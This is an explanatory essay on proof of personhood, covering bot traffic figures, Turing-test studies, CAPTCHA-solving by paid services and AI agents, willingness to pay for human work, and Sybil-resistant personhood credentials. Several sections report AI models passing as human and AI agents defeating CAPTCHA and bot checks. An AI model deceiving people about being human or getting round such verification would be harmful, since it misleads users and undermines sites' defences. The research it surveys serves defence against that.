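# Proof of Personhood and the Market for Verified Human Contact

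## What cheap AI changed and what can be certified about a human

Proof of personhood is evidence that an account or request on a computer network has a human behind it, usually one who has not already been counted. Researchers working on cryptocurrencies introduced the term in 2017. They worried that one participant could open a thousand accounts and collect a thousand shares of whatever the network handed out. The worry has since spread beyond cryptocurrency. Software can now imitate a person's writing, voice, face and work for very little money, so a dating site, a bank's call centre or a public consultation can no longer assume that whoever writes or speaks is human.

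Two markets have formed around this problem. In one, people buy human contact and human work, such as an hour with a therapist, a painted portrait or a support line that a person answers. In the other, websites and firms look for proof that a human is there, which may come from an iris scan, a check against a state identity document or a badge on a profile. The two markets overlap when the buyer cannot see the seller. Someone who pays for a human tutor by text message cannot check that the tutor is human, whereas a barber's customer needs no certificate. Demand in one market is also a poor guide to demand in the other. A patient may care a great deal about having a human nurse but not about iris scans, while a shop may want proof of personhood only to stop one customer from claiming a welcome discount many times.

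The trade in proof has its own vocabulary. A credential is a digital statement about its holder that somebody else has signed, much as a university signs a diploma. The body that checks a person and grants the credential is the issuer, and the site or service that asks for the proof and checks it is the verifier. A personhood credential is a credential of a particular kind: it proves that its holder is a person without saying which one, and each person can get at most one from a given issuer. Its main purpose is to stop Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many by running multiple fake identities. (John Douceur showed in 2002 that such attacks are always possible where no central authority vouches for identities.)

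### Five claims about a human

The words "verified human" can carry at least five different claims, and it is easy to take proof of one for proof of another.

1. A human is behind this account. A student selling a bicycle online wants to know that the buyer messaging her is somebody who could turn up on Saturday. Whether he has other accounts is no concern of hers.
2. The human has no second account here. A town council runs an online poll on closing a street to cars. Real residents may hold every one of the accounts, and the poll is still worthless if one resident holds forty.
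3. The human is present now. A man gets a video call from his daughter's account, asking for money. The account is certainly hers. He needs to know whether she is on the line.
4. The human made this work. A couple pays a poet for verses to read at their wedding. A poet with a flawless proof of personhood can still paste in a machine's verses.
5. A human answers for this program. A restaurant takes a booking for eight from somebody's AI assistant. It can do without a human on the phone so long as one stands behind the reservation.

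A single proof can support only some of these claims, as the scheme proposed in Porcelli's *Clear Human Web* (2026) shows. A person shows a state-issued digital identity to an issuer once and gets back a limited stock of anonymous proofs, valid for a fixed period called an epoch. The person's browser then uses one proof at each site that requests one. The proof establishes that some person vouches for the browser and that, within one epoch, nobody can appear at that site as more than a set number of visitors, ideally one. This cap depends on a limit that the European Union's identity wallets do not yet enforce. The proof does not establish that the person who vouches is the one reading, or that a person wrote the page being vouched for. Porcelli says outright that a machine may have written it. Programs may also enter, within the quota of whoever vouches for them. Because the proof does not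 identify that person to the site, the restaurant would have nobody to charge if the party of eight failed to show up.

The claims also remain valid for different lengths of time. A careful check that somebody has enrolled only once may stay valid for years, as long as the holder does not give the credential to someone else, while evidence that the daughter is on the line expires when the call ends.

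### Spotting the machines instead

Credentials would be unnecessary if websites could recognise machines and turn them away. Machines now account for much of the web's traffic. Imperva, a security company in the French Thales group, put automated traffic at over 53% of all web traffic in 2025, up from 51% the year before, in its *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026). Osmonbekov's *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (2026) reports that bots made 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026 on the network of Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for millions of websites. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had not expected bots to exceed 50% until 2027.

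These figures are easy to misread because they count requests, and a program can request thousands of pages while a person reads one. IBM's *The web's top user?* (2026) raised the same caution about the Cloudflare number. Much of the automation doesn't imitate people or even involve AI. In its review of 2025, Cloudflare (2025) attributed 4.5% of requests for web pages to Google's crawler and 4.2% to all other AI bots together. Thales classed 40% of internet traffic as hostile "bad bots", according to Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* (2026). Programs that click links and fill in forms as a user would are the most relevant to personhood, and their traffic is growing fastest. Osmonbekov cites an estimate from the firm HUMAN Security that traffic from such agents grew by 7,851% in a year.

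No company sees the whole web, and there is no standard way to measure bots. Detection systems count the programs that declare themselves or match a known pattern, so a program that behaves enough like a person is counted as a person. The systems also mistake people for programs. A University of Bamberg study that Osmonbekov describes found that they misclassified 7% to 15% of real traffic. A site that tightens its filter to catch more agents will probably also block more of its customers.

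Text is no easier to sort into human and machine than traffic is. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) estimated that by mid-2025 AI had written or helped write roughly 35% of newly published websites, up from almost none before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The estimate came from running a detector on 33 monthly samples of English-language sites from the Internet Archive, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*.

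The share among all existing pages is lower because many are old. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages in many languages from web crawls between 2019 and August 2026. About 24% of pages in the latest crawl contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. That share has risen 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. It is highest, at 27.5%, on the sites with the fewest important links pointing to them, which are mostly those of small businesses, local organisations and individuals. On the best-connected sites it is 11.6%.

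Visokay and colleagues had to correct for their detectors' errors to get these numbers. One detector caught only about 15% of the machine-written text in a benchmark of languages other than English. Another flagged a fair number of pages from before 2022, when hardly any text on the web came from a language model. Statistical correction can fix an average, but it can't help a site judge one page or one applicant, because knowing that a detector wrongly flags two people in a hundred does not identify those two. Even a perfect detector would not settle who made a work. The 24% includes pages that no human wrote, but also the page of a shopkeeper who wrote it herself and let a chatbot rewrite some of its sentences.

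### Asking questions

A person might do better than software by talking to whoever is on the other side. Jones and Bergen (2026) tested this in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, using the game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator chats by text on a split screen with two witnesses at once, a human and a machine, and both try to come across as human. After at most five minutes, the interrogator picks the one he believes is the person. They recruited 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a service that pays research participants. Everyone played four rounds as interrogator and four as witness, which left 1,023 games to analyse.

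Random guessing would pick the machine as the human half the time. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73% of its games when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When it was told only to convince the interrogator, with some background on the game and recent news, the figure fell to 36%, so much of its success depended on the persona. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B scored 56% with the persona and 38% without. Interrogators picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in only 23% of its games, which is good evidence that they were paying attention.

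Jones and Bergen repeated the five-minute game with 205 new Prolific participants and a fixed length of fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which won 59% of its games. The change of model makes it hard to say what effect the extra time had. LLaMa allows a cleaner comparison because it played in both versions, and its win rate among Prolific participants fell from 65% in the short games to 56% in the long ones. More time may help people identify the AI a little, but neither model fell below chance.

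The interrogators were laypeople with no training and no reward for being right, and experts with money at stake might do better. But neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted who would guess correctly. Questions about human experiences were among the least useful. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or tried to override the machine's instructions, but few thought to do either, and both would seem odd in a first message on a dating site.

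GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test is also bad news for people who want to prove they are human, because in every game it won, a real person tried to be recognised as a person and failed. Jones and Bergen call such systems "counterfeit people" and warn that, like counterfeit money, they may debase the real thing. Their experiment did not measure any such loss of value, but the reasoning is plausible, because an honest human tutor loses something when her pupils cannot tell her from software. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones advises people to be much less confident that a stranger online is human.

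### The fall of the CAPTCHA

A CAPTCHA (Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart) automates Turing's game by setting a task that people can do and programs supposedly cannot, such as picking out the photographs that contain traffic lights. Paid human solvers undermined the test before machines did. By 2010, Porcelli notes, a market was reselling human labour to solve CAPTCHAs for as little as one dollar per thousand. From then on, CAPTCHAs deterred only schemes that earned less than a tenth of a cent per attempt.

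Solving services are still in business, and many of their solvers are now programs. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) tested seven commercial services that charge between $0.10 and $5.00 per thousand solutions. They made 100 attempts with each service on each type of test it claimed to handle, and counted an attempt as successful if the test's maker accepted it.

| Test | What the visitor sees | Services that offer to solve it | Success rate |
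|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v2 | A checkbox or nothing, sometimes followed by a picture grid | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| Cloudflare Turnstile | A checkbox or nothing | 6 of 7 | 100% |
| hCaptcha, easy | Simple pictures | 2 of 7 | 100% |
| hCaptcha, hard | Harder pictures and puzzles | 2 of 7 | 58% and 100% |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | Nothing | 7 of 7 | 0% to 63%, average 23% |

Google's reCAPTCHA v3, the one that held up, sets no task. It uses background signals to score each visit between 0 and 1. Site owners prefer it, and Ousat and colleagues found it on 24,073 of the 35,786 sites where they detected any of these products. The 23% average covers only solver services. The same study also tested AI agents that operate a browser themselves. Two of these agents failed reCAPTCHA v3 in all 20 attempts, but passed it at least 18 times out of 20 under different test conditions.

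Some tests still stop machines. *HLL* (Song, Su et al., 2026) tested eight AI models on ten kinds of interactive CAPTCHA, such as dragging a slider into line or clicking icons in the right order. On plain pages the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90%. The researchers then accepted an answer only if the clicks and drags that led to it also made sense. Under that rule the highest average was 45%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88% to 24% on the same eight kinds of task. Checking how an answer was reached can therefore distinguish machines from people even when checking the answer alone cannot.

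This advantage probably will not last. The models in *HLL* date from spring 2026 or earlier, their makers have since released stronger ones, and none of the eight was specially trained for CAPTCHAs. Such training can make a large difference. *CaptchaArena* (2026) compared a specially trained agent with a general one on four interactive tasks, which were chosen to bring out the contrast. The trained agent passed between 44% and 100% of the time, and the general one between 0% and 3.5%.

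Salman and Bicakci (2026), in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, tested how long a new defence lasts. Their solver reached 85.4% accuracy on picture tests with 16 categories of object. They then simulated a year in which the test's operator altered its images every month to defeat the solver, and the solver recovered in every round. A real operator could replace the whole task instead of only altering the pictures, so its defences might last longer. Even so, a site that relies on such tests should plan to replace them every few months. Each replacement also burdens the people who must solve it. Porcelli observes that the puzzles have been getting harder for humans, and people with poor eyesight or learning disabilities have the most trouble with them.

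Even a CAPTCHA that no machine could pass would not solve the town council's problem. It would show only that a human did a small task at that moment, and the same person could do it again for the next account. Paid solvers in 2010 did this for a dollar per thousand CAPTCHAs. To know that forty accounts belong to forty different residents, the council needs someone to have checked the residents.

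## Testing whether people will pay for a human

The town council needs one account per resident whether or not anyone in town minds dealing with machines. But a business that sells human work or human contact pays wages that a rival using software avoids, and it may also have to pay to prove that its staff are human. Unless its people do the job better than a machine would, it can recover these costs only from customers who will pay a human premium, which is an extra amount for a good or service because a human made or provides it.

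### Why demand for humans might grow

In his April 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas argues that people will spend a growing share of their money on human work as AI makes everything else cheap. He begins with Starbucks, which spent years automating its cafes, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, credited handwritten notes on cups, but also ceramic cups and better seats, so it is hard to know how much the baristas contributed.

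The general argument starts with AI lowering the price of ordinary goods and services, so that a household on the same pay can buy more. Its real income has risen, but it won't spread the gain evenly, because goods differ in their income elasticity, which is the percentage by which demand for a good rises when income rises by 1%. If a family's real income rises by 10% and it buys 3% more food and 15% more music lessons, the elasticities are 0.3 and 1.5, and its budget shifts from food towards lessons. As a country gets richer, money and jobs move towards goods with high elasticities, like the lessons. Imas expects many of these to be goods that people value partly because a human provides them, and calls this part of the economy the relational sector. Its workers include teachers, nurses, therapists, tailors, personal chefs and live performers.

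Something similar happened to farming. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do today. People can eat only so much, so once machines had made food cheap, Americans spent more of their money on other things. To explain such shifts, Imas relies on a 2021 study by the economists Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri. By Imas's account, they attribute over 75% of the movement between sectors to rising incomes and only about a quarter to changes in relative prices. If incomes matter that much, human services can become a larger part of the economy even when automation cuts costs at a similar rate everywhere, because their growth does not depend mainly on becoming more expensive relative to everything else.

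Comin and his co-authors, however, were explaining the long shift from agriculture to manufacturing and then to services. Services include insurance and mobile phone contracts as well as nursing, so their estimate does not show that richer people want a human in particular.

Imas argues that people enjoy having what others cannot have. There is always somebody left to outdo, so this desire is hard to satisfy and should take up a growing share of spending as people get richer. *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2024) found that people would pay more for a good when the experimenters barred others from getting it. Shutting randomly chosen people out of an auction also raised the bids of those who remained. Imas reports that willingness to pay roughly doubled in these experiments. The buyers were anonymous, so they could not show off, and the exclusion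 was random, so it gave no hint about quality.

In newer work with Graelin Mandel, Imas had people bid on physical art prints. The descriptions varied how much AI had contributed and whether the print was the only copy. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made prints by 44% and of AI-made prints by 21%. Imas concludes that people see anything AI has worked on as reproducible, even if the seller promises there is only one copy.

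The exclusivity experiments are good news for artists who sell single works, but they are weak evidence about demand for human nurses, because patients do not value a nurse for being unavailable to other patients. Imas gives other reasons for wanting a human in such jobs, including attention, memory and warmth, but the experiments did not test them.

The claim assumes that machines will be able to replicate most human production, which Imas calls "a big if". Imas predicts only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of the economy, not that workers' share of total income will rise or even hold steady. Imas also cautions that land, energy and computing power may stay scarce too and absorb much of the new income, and that the argument applies best to rich countries. Countries that depend on making commodities for the rich world may lose their customers before they can afford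 a relational sector.

In a comment under the essay, the economist Philip Trammell raises an objection that Imas's model does not address. The rich have probably spent a larger share of their money than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet the share of spending that goes to human performers is still close to zero. Trammell's explanation is that people kept inventing other things to buy. If so, the habits of today's rich, who do spend a larger share on things like dining out and education, are evidence of what people would buy if they had more money and the same products to choose from. They are much weaker evidence of what people will buy once AI has created products nobody has thought of yet. Imas replies to a related point, the decline of craftsmen, by arguing that factory goods replaced craftsmen's work while most households were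 still short of money, and that spending will return to human work once necessities are cheap enough. That may be right, but it is a forecast, and it leaves open how many new machine-made pleasures will compete for the same money.

### Games and stories

A firm can find out now what its own customers would pay. Asking them is the cheapest method, but it probably overstates what they would pay, because they don't have to spend any money when they answer. In the survey behind *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-made work.

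Economists prefer to have people answer with real money at stake, often using the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method. A buyer names the most she would pay for something, and then a random draw sets the price. If the price is below her maximum, she pays it and gets the good. Otherwise she keeps her money. She has no reason to misstate her maximum, because she could miss a purchase she wanted if she named too little, or have to pay more than the good is worth to her if she named too much.

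In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) used this method in a small market for computer games with 1,025 participants. Human designers started from a plain black-and-white game, such as a version of Tetris, and improved it by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent. For the competing games, a language model wrote one paragraph of ideas and the same coding agent carried them out, with no human involved. Consumers tried a game and then named the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play it for at least a minute instead of the plain original. The designers were 296 ordinary participants, who also acted as consumers, and 180 people who worked in creative jobs such as game development and graphic design. The other 549 participants were consumers only.

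In the first study, consumers would pay an average of 47 cents for a game that AI had designed alone and 37 cents for one with a human designer. The professionals' games earned better ratings than the amateurs' but also sold for less than the AI's. Before they saw the AI's ideas, the designers had expected their own games to sell for more than the AI's, amateurs by 9 cents and professionals by 17, so a firm should not rely on its creative staff to estimate how much their involvement is worth.

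To separate a game's quality from buyers' interest in who made it, Conlon and Schwardmann told some consumers how each game had been made (the disclosed arm) and left others uninformed (the blind arm). If consumers valued having a human designer for its own sake, the AI games' advantage would be smaller in the disclosed arm. The advantage was 6.8 cents in the blind arm and 6.0 cents in the disclosed arm, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Consumers in the blind arm could not tell who had designed which game. In the second round of buying, they gave AI games a 59.3% chance of having a human designer and human games a 58.2% chance. Consumers in the disclosed arm did absorb the information, later recalling it correctly for 92.8% of games. Telling consumers that the human designer would receive their money did not help the human games either.

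The result does not rule out a human premium. Conlon and Schwardmann report a p-value of 0.79 for the difference between the arms, which implies a margin of error of roughly 6 cents either way. Their data are therefore compatible with a premium of 5 cents on a 37-cent game, or about 14%, which could decide whether a business survives.

The "human" games were also made partly by AI, so consumers in the disclosed arm chose between a game by a participant working with an AI and a game by an AI alone. They seem to have cared little whether a person had directed the AI, but they might have cared if a person had programmed the game by hand. This comparison is the relevant one for many firms, because their designers and copywriters already use AI.

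The result's relevance to another product depends on how closely that product resembles a one-minute game. The player uses the game alone, never meets the designer, and cannot frame it or give it to a friend. Stock photographs, advertising jingles and most phone games are similar. A wedding poem differs because the couple will read it aloud to people who know them and may well mention the poet. Conlon and Schwardmann expect their findings to apply to creative work that sustains many mid-level jobs. They are less sure about markets with stars, such as music and books, and leave open the possibility that buyers would pay for a human they had got to know.

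Authorship can matter more in a short story. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had 654 Americans read a short biography of the writer Jason Brown and then the first part of a story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. OpenAI's GPT-4 had written the story in Brown's style. Half the participants learned that ChatGPT was the author, and the rest assumed that Brown was. The story broke off before the ending, and participants stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the rest and how many minutes of dull typing they would do for it.

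Readers who knew ChatGPT had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower than those who thought Brown had, with the largest drops in authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. But the two groups differed by only 0.2 cents, or about 1%, in the money they offered, and by about two seconds in the time they offered to work. Readers who knew about ChatGPT also spent almost as long reading. Afterwards, 36.6% of all participants said they would pay more for human writing, mostly because they found it more meaningful or cared about writers' livelihoods. Among these participants, those who knew about ChatGPT rated the story half a standard deviation lower than those who thought Brown had written it, but offered the same amount.

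Abel and Johnson sold the ending of a story to people who had already read the beginning, and their curiosity about the plot may have outweighed any objection to an AI author. Someone choosing a novel in a shop might reject a machine-written one. She might also pay more for a human-written one because other people will see it on her shelf, whereas the participants decided in private. Still, the experiment seriously weakens the argument that low ratings of AI work show customers will pay to avoid it.

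Product type may matter as well. In *Are You Willing to Pay for Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Products?*, Sikhondze, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran randomised experiments with a functional product, a creative one and one in between. Telling people that a human had made the product had no effect for the functional product or the highly creative one. Together with the results for the games and the story, this suggests that a "made by a human" label alone is worth little on something anyone can copy. The best evidence for a premium comes from Imas and Mandel's prints, where the seller had to offer the only copy.

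### When nobody says who made it

Outside the laboratory, most works carry no label. Music streaming gives an idea of what happens then, because AI has made songs almost free to produce. Jesper Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that Deezer, a streaming service based in Paris, was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in October 2026. They made up more than half of all new tracks on peak days but accounted for only 1–3% of listening.

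AI music's low share of streams may mean that listeners want humans, but other explanations fit too. Deezer uses software to detect AI tracks, labels them, and keeps them out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) attributes the low share to these measures. A fair test would compare the AI tracks with new songs by unknown human musicians that Deezer had also left out of its recommendations. Fraud, on the other hand, inflates AI music's share. Wendel writes that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If that rate still held, genuine listening to AI music could be as low as 0.15–0.45% of all streams. The number of uploads reflects how cheap the tracks are to make and how attractive the fraud is, so it is almost no evidence of what people want to hear.

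Deezer also commissioned a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries in November 2025. In a blind test with two AI songs and one human song, 97% could not tell which was which. Yet 45% of streaming users wanted to be able to filter out all AI music. Deezer plans to give them a switch to do this by the end of 2026. How many people turn it on, and leave it on, will be better evidence of demand than the survey. But because the switch will be free, its use won't show that people would pay to filter out AI music.

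When people can't tell whether a human or an AI made a work, they tend to credit a human if they like it. In late 2024 a blog published 50 pictures, 26 of them by AI, and asked readers to judge which ones humans had made and to name a favourite. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed the answers of 9,152 people who did both. These people judged their favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6% of the time. The pattern held for all 50 pictures and was about as strong for AI pictures as for human ones. Of the people most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite. In every group, from the most hostile to the most enthusiastic, between a third and two fifths of people chose an AI picture that they thought a human had made.

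The data cannot show whether people enjoyed a picture more because they thought a person had made it, or thought so because the picture moved them. Chen and colleagues found the same link in an experiment with poems, where 230 people rated each poem before guessing its author. Under either explanation, people who prize human art may be quite happy with a machine's picture as long as they believe a person made it. Where buyers pay a premium for human work, a seller of unlabelled AI pictures can charge it too. This is the commercial case for certifying art, and it depends on how buyers would react to learning the truth.

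### Comfort from a human or a machine

People who want comfort usually think about who is offering it, though they can enjoy a game without thinking about who designed it. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults about 45 tasks that an AI agent might do for them. Respondents were more willing to hand over travel arrangements and routine messages than anything to do with their mental or physical health, but this survey, too, recorded only what people said they would do.

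Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested whether people value a reply more when they believe a human wrote it. In nine studies, 6,282 participants described emotional situations from their lives and received sympathetic replies. AI wrote the replies, but some participants were led to believe that a human had. They rated the supposedly human replies as more empathic and supportive, and had more positive and fewer negative feelings after reading them. The result held for different language models and reply lengths. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, which makes sense, since a program that writes "I feel for you" may not feel anything. When participants wanted emotional engagement and could choose, they consistently chose a human.

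Rubin and colleagues also found that some participants suspected, without any prompting, that AI had helped the supposed human to write. The more they believed this, the less empathy and support they perceived. A counsellor who types every word herself could therefore be worth less to a client who wonders whether AI helped her. A proof of personhood would only partly help her, as with the wedding poet.

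*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey and two experiments with 1,951 people. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to share it with a chatbot or a human stranger. Between 63% and 76% chose the chatbot, depending on the study. On average, they expected a human to be more supportive but more judgmental, and both expectations helped predict their choice.

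In the two experiments, the researchers then assigned participants a partner at random, regardless of their choice, and told them whether it was a human or the AI. Each pair chatted by text for five minutes. The AI outscored human listeners on empathy, enjoyment and the wish to continue only among people who had asked for it. People who had wanted a human but got the AI rated it about as highly as others rated the human listeners, though they were somewhat more satisfied. An automated check found the AI's messages equally empathic in both groups, so the difference in ratings probably came from what people had wanted.

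This qualifies several earlier findings that AI comforts people better than humans do. But people who had asked for a human and got one still felt less supported than they had expected. The humans were untrained strangers who had only five minutes, though, and a friend or a therapist would be harder for the AI to outperform.

The same experiments show that a preference for humans can weaken after people use AI. After one chat with the AI, 70.1% of participants said they would choose an AI over a human stranger the next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. In a study run with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues then followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. At the start, 82.1% would choose a human to discuss personal matters and 25.4% would choose AI (they could pick both). By the end, 76.5% would choose a human and 31.9% would choose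 AI.

Among participants told to discuss personal topics, the share who would choose AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. Both shares barely moved among those who discussed impersonal topics, so getting used to the software doesn't fully explain the shift. The study measured what people said they would do, not whom they turned to, and no participant in either team's experiments had to pay for the human. The study also excluded many of the 2,539 people who had enrolled, mostly because they missed daily tasks or surveys, and those who stick with a chatbot for a month may be easier to win over. Even so, a company that surveys its customers before they have tried the AI will probably overestimate how many will want a human a year later.

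### When people would rather have a machine

People who fear being judged may prefer a robot to a human. Holthöwer and Van Doorn found that shoppers preferred a robot when buying something embarrassing, such as medicine for a sexually transmitted disease. In *Human or Robot?*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) later tested whether this holds when people spend their own money. They used records from 32 parcel stations at Chinese universities, where customers could pay to have a package delivered by a robot vehicle or a human courier. Between January and November 2024, customers made this choice 241,517 times and chose the robot 57% of the time. They were about 11 percentage points more likely to choose the robot when the package contained condoms, sex toys or lingerie than when it contained something else.

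Price mattered more than embarrassment, even though the sums were small (a yuan is worth about 14 US cents). When one station cut its fee for human delivery from two yuan to one, the robot's share fell by 27 percentage points compared with stations that kept their prices. The share fell by 20 points at a second station, which made human delivery free instead of charging one yuan, and by 15 points at a third, which raised its robot fee by one yuan. A fourth station raised its robot fee by 0.6 yuan, with hardly any effect. Each of these estimates comes from one station, where something else might have changed at the same time.

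Customers also tended to choose the delivery method they had last used. Those whose last delivery had come by robot were 25 percentage points more likely than newcomers to choose a robot, and those who had last used a courier were 50 points less likely. Li and colleagues attribute this to habit, although students who had always preferred couriers would show the same pattern.

A courier at the door involves very little human contact, and customers collected about 97% of packages themselves instead of using either service. The findings are therefore a better guide to supermarket tills and hotel check-ins than to therapy. Some customers, however, want a human because the service is not intimate. Li and colleagues cite a study in which guests of luxury businesses were less keen on robots than other customers were, because they enjoyed feeling superior to whoever served them, a feeling a robot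 cannot give them.

### A way to test demand

Suppose an online language school is deciding whether to replace some of its human conversation partners with AI, and whether to pay for certificates proving that the rest are human. The experiments above suggest how it could test both choices.

The school should charge real money, because most learners will say in a survey that they prefer a human, as most people did in *Struggle Premium*. It could offer both kinds of lesson openly and vary the price difference between cities, keeping it fixed in some of them for comparison, much as the Chinese parcel stations did by accident. If raising the extra charge for a human from $2 to $5 drives away half the customers, the school will have learned more about what they will pay than it could from a questionnaire.

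Next, it has to separate the value of a human from the quality of the lesson. Here blind and disclosed arms help. The school sells human and AI versions to some people who know which is which and to others who don't, and compares the price gaps:

human premium = (human price − AI price, when buyers know) − (human price − AI price, when they don't)

For Conlon and Schwardmann's games, this is −6.0 − (−6.8), or 0.8 cents. The method suits recorded lessons, exercises and other goods that buyers can judge without knowing the maker. In *Valuing AI Art*, Heinrich (2026) registered a similar experiment, an auction of artworks and of mugs with poems on them in which only some bidders learn whether the maker was a human or an AI. The method is harder to use for live conversation, because a school that lets learners mistake a program for a person is deceiving them. For live lessons, the school may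 have to let learners choose knowing which teacher is human, then compare people's ratings to see how much of the gap is due to quality.

Buyers in the blind arm should also say whether they think a human or an AI made the product. If most of them assume a human did, as people tend to with pictures they like, the blind price already includes some human premium and the formula will understate it. Researchers can address this by analyzing buyers who guessed human separately from those who guessed AI, although liking the product may have influenced their guesses.

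The experiment needs a separate arm to test whether learners will pay for proof that a teacher is human. In the experiments on games and stories, participants had only the researchers' word for who had made what, and little reason to doubt it. A school's customers may doubt its word, so it should offer some learners a teacher it merely describes as human and others a teacher with a certificate, at the same range of prices. If certified teachers bring in 30 cents more per lesson and the certificate costs 50 cents per lesson to run, the school can drop the certificate and keep its teachers.

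The test should run for weeks with the same customers. Novelty can make the AI seem better than it is in the first lesson, and loyalty to a familiar teacher can take months to develop. Continued use can also shift people toward the AI, as it did over 28 days with ChatGPT. The test needs enough learners to detect a premium large enough to matter to the school's budget, even after some drop out. If 60% choose a human teacher in the first week and 40% still pay for one in the twelfth, the school should plan its hiring around the 40% and keep checking whether that figure is still falling.

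## Choosing who vouches for a person

A language school that wants certificates for its teachers has to decide whose certificates to accept, and so does a town council that wants one account per resident. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) proved that, without an authority, neither testing applicants nor letting existing members vouch for new ones can reliably stop one party from posing as many.

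### Why somebody has to vouch

Douceur, then at Microsoft Research, studied computers that share work such as storing files. Copying a file to what appear to be five machines protects it only if they are separate machines. In his model, participants communicate only through a network that delivers every message to everyone, so they know each other only by the identities they present. An honest participant presents one identity, while an attacker presents as many as possible. The model's other assumptions favor the defenders, because messages always arrive and nobody can break the encryption.

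Suppose a participant tests newcomers with a computing puzzle and a time limit. The weakest honest machine must be able to solve the puzzle in time, so an attacker with 500 times that machine's power can solve 500 puzzles and gain 500 identities. The participant must also test everyone at once. Otherwise an attacker can reuse the same machine for puzzle after puzzle and collect identities without limit.

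If members accept any newcomer whom ten existing members vouch for, ten attackers can vouch for any number of invented newcomers. Fewer than ten can do the same if they have enough computing power to pose as ten. Also, if 1,000 honest members run their tests at different times, an attacker with a single weak machine can present a different identity to each group of ten and end up with 100 identities.

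Sybil attacks, in which one participant poses as many, fail only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests everyone at the same moment, and each identity needs more participants to vouch for it than there are attackers in the whole system. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for any large system. His proof does not rule out schemes based on physical meetings, because people, unlike the machines in his model, can meet in person, and nobody can be in two places at once.

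It also leaves open who the authority should be. A system may depend on one without its designers intending it. Douceur's examples include a storage network that identified machines partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on ICANN, the organisation that oversees those addresses. Similarly, a website that allows one account per phone number relies on phone companies, which never agreed to count people. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gave no method to ensure that each participant gets only one identity. In practice this takes a manual or in-person check, which can be expensive, and the authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

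### Personhood credentials

In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues described what such an authority should do but didn't settle who it should be. The group included people from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, and they disagreed about the best root of trust. A root of trust is whatever an issuer relies on to tell people apart, such as passports, fingerprints or acquaintances.

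The proposal has two requirements. First, an issuer must give each person at most one credential. It checks for duplicates at enrolment, and it makes credentials expire or rechecks holders periodically, so that a stolen or sold credential eventually stops working. Second, the credential must protect the holder's privacy. A holder has a different pseudonym at each site, and nobody can link these pseudonyms, even if the sites and the issuer pool their records. A site can still recognise a credential already used there, so it can refuse a second account or keep out someone it has banned.

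The two requirements conflict when someone loses her phone. An issuer that kept no record of which credential it gave her cannot tell which one to cancel. Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry periods as a partial remedy, because she would soon need a new credential anyway.

Adler and colleagues also want several issuers. If a single issuer served everyone, people who distrusted it would have to use it anyway or go without, and anyone it wrongly refused would have nowhere else to go. With three issuers, though, one person could open three accounts at a site that accepts them all. Adler and colleagues find this acceptable because three accounts do much less damage than 100, but it might not be acceptable to a council running a close vote. A site can reduce the overlap by picking issuers that serve different people, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents.

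Adler and colleagues acknowledge other limits to the proposal. A holder can hand a verified account to an AI. Sites can still track people by other means, and a dishonest site could use a personhood check as a pretext for collecting pictures of passports. An issuer could create credentials for people who do not exist. A hostile government could withhold credentials from dissidents.

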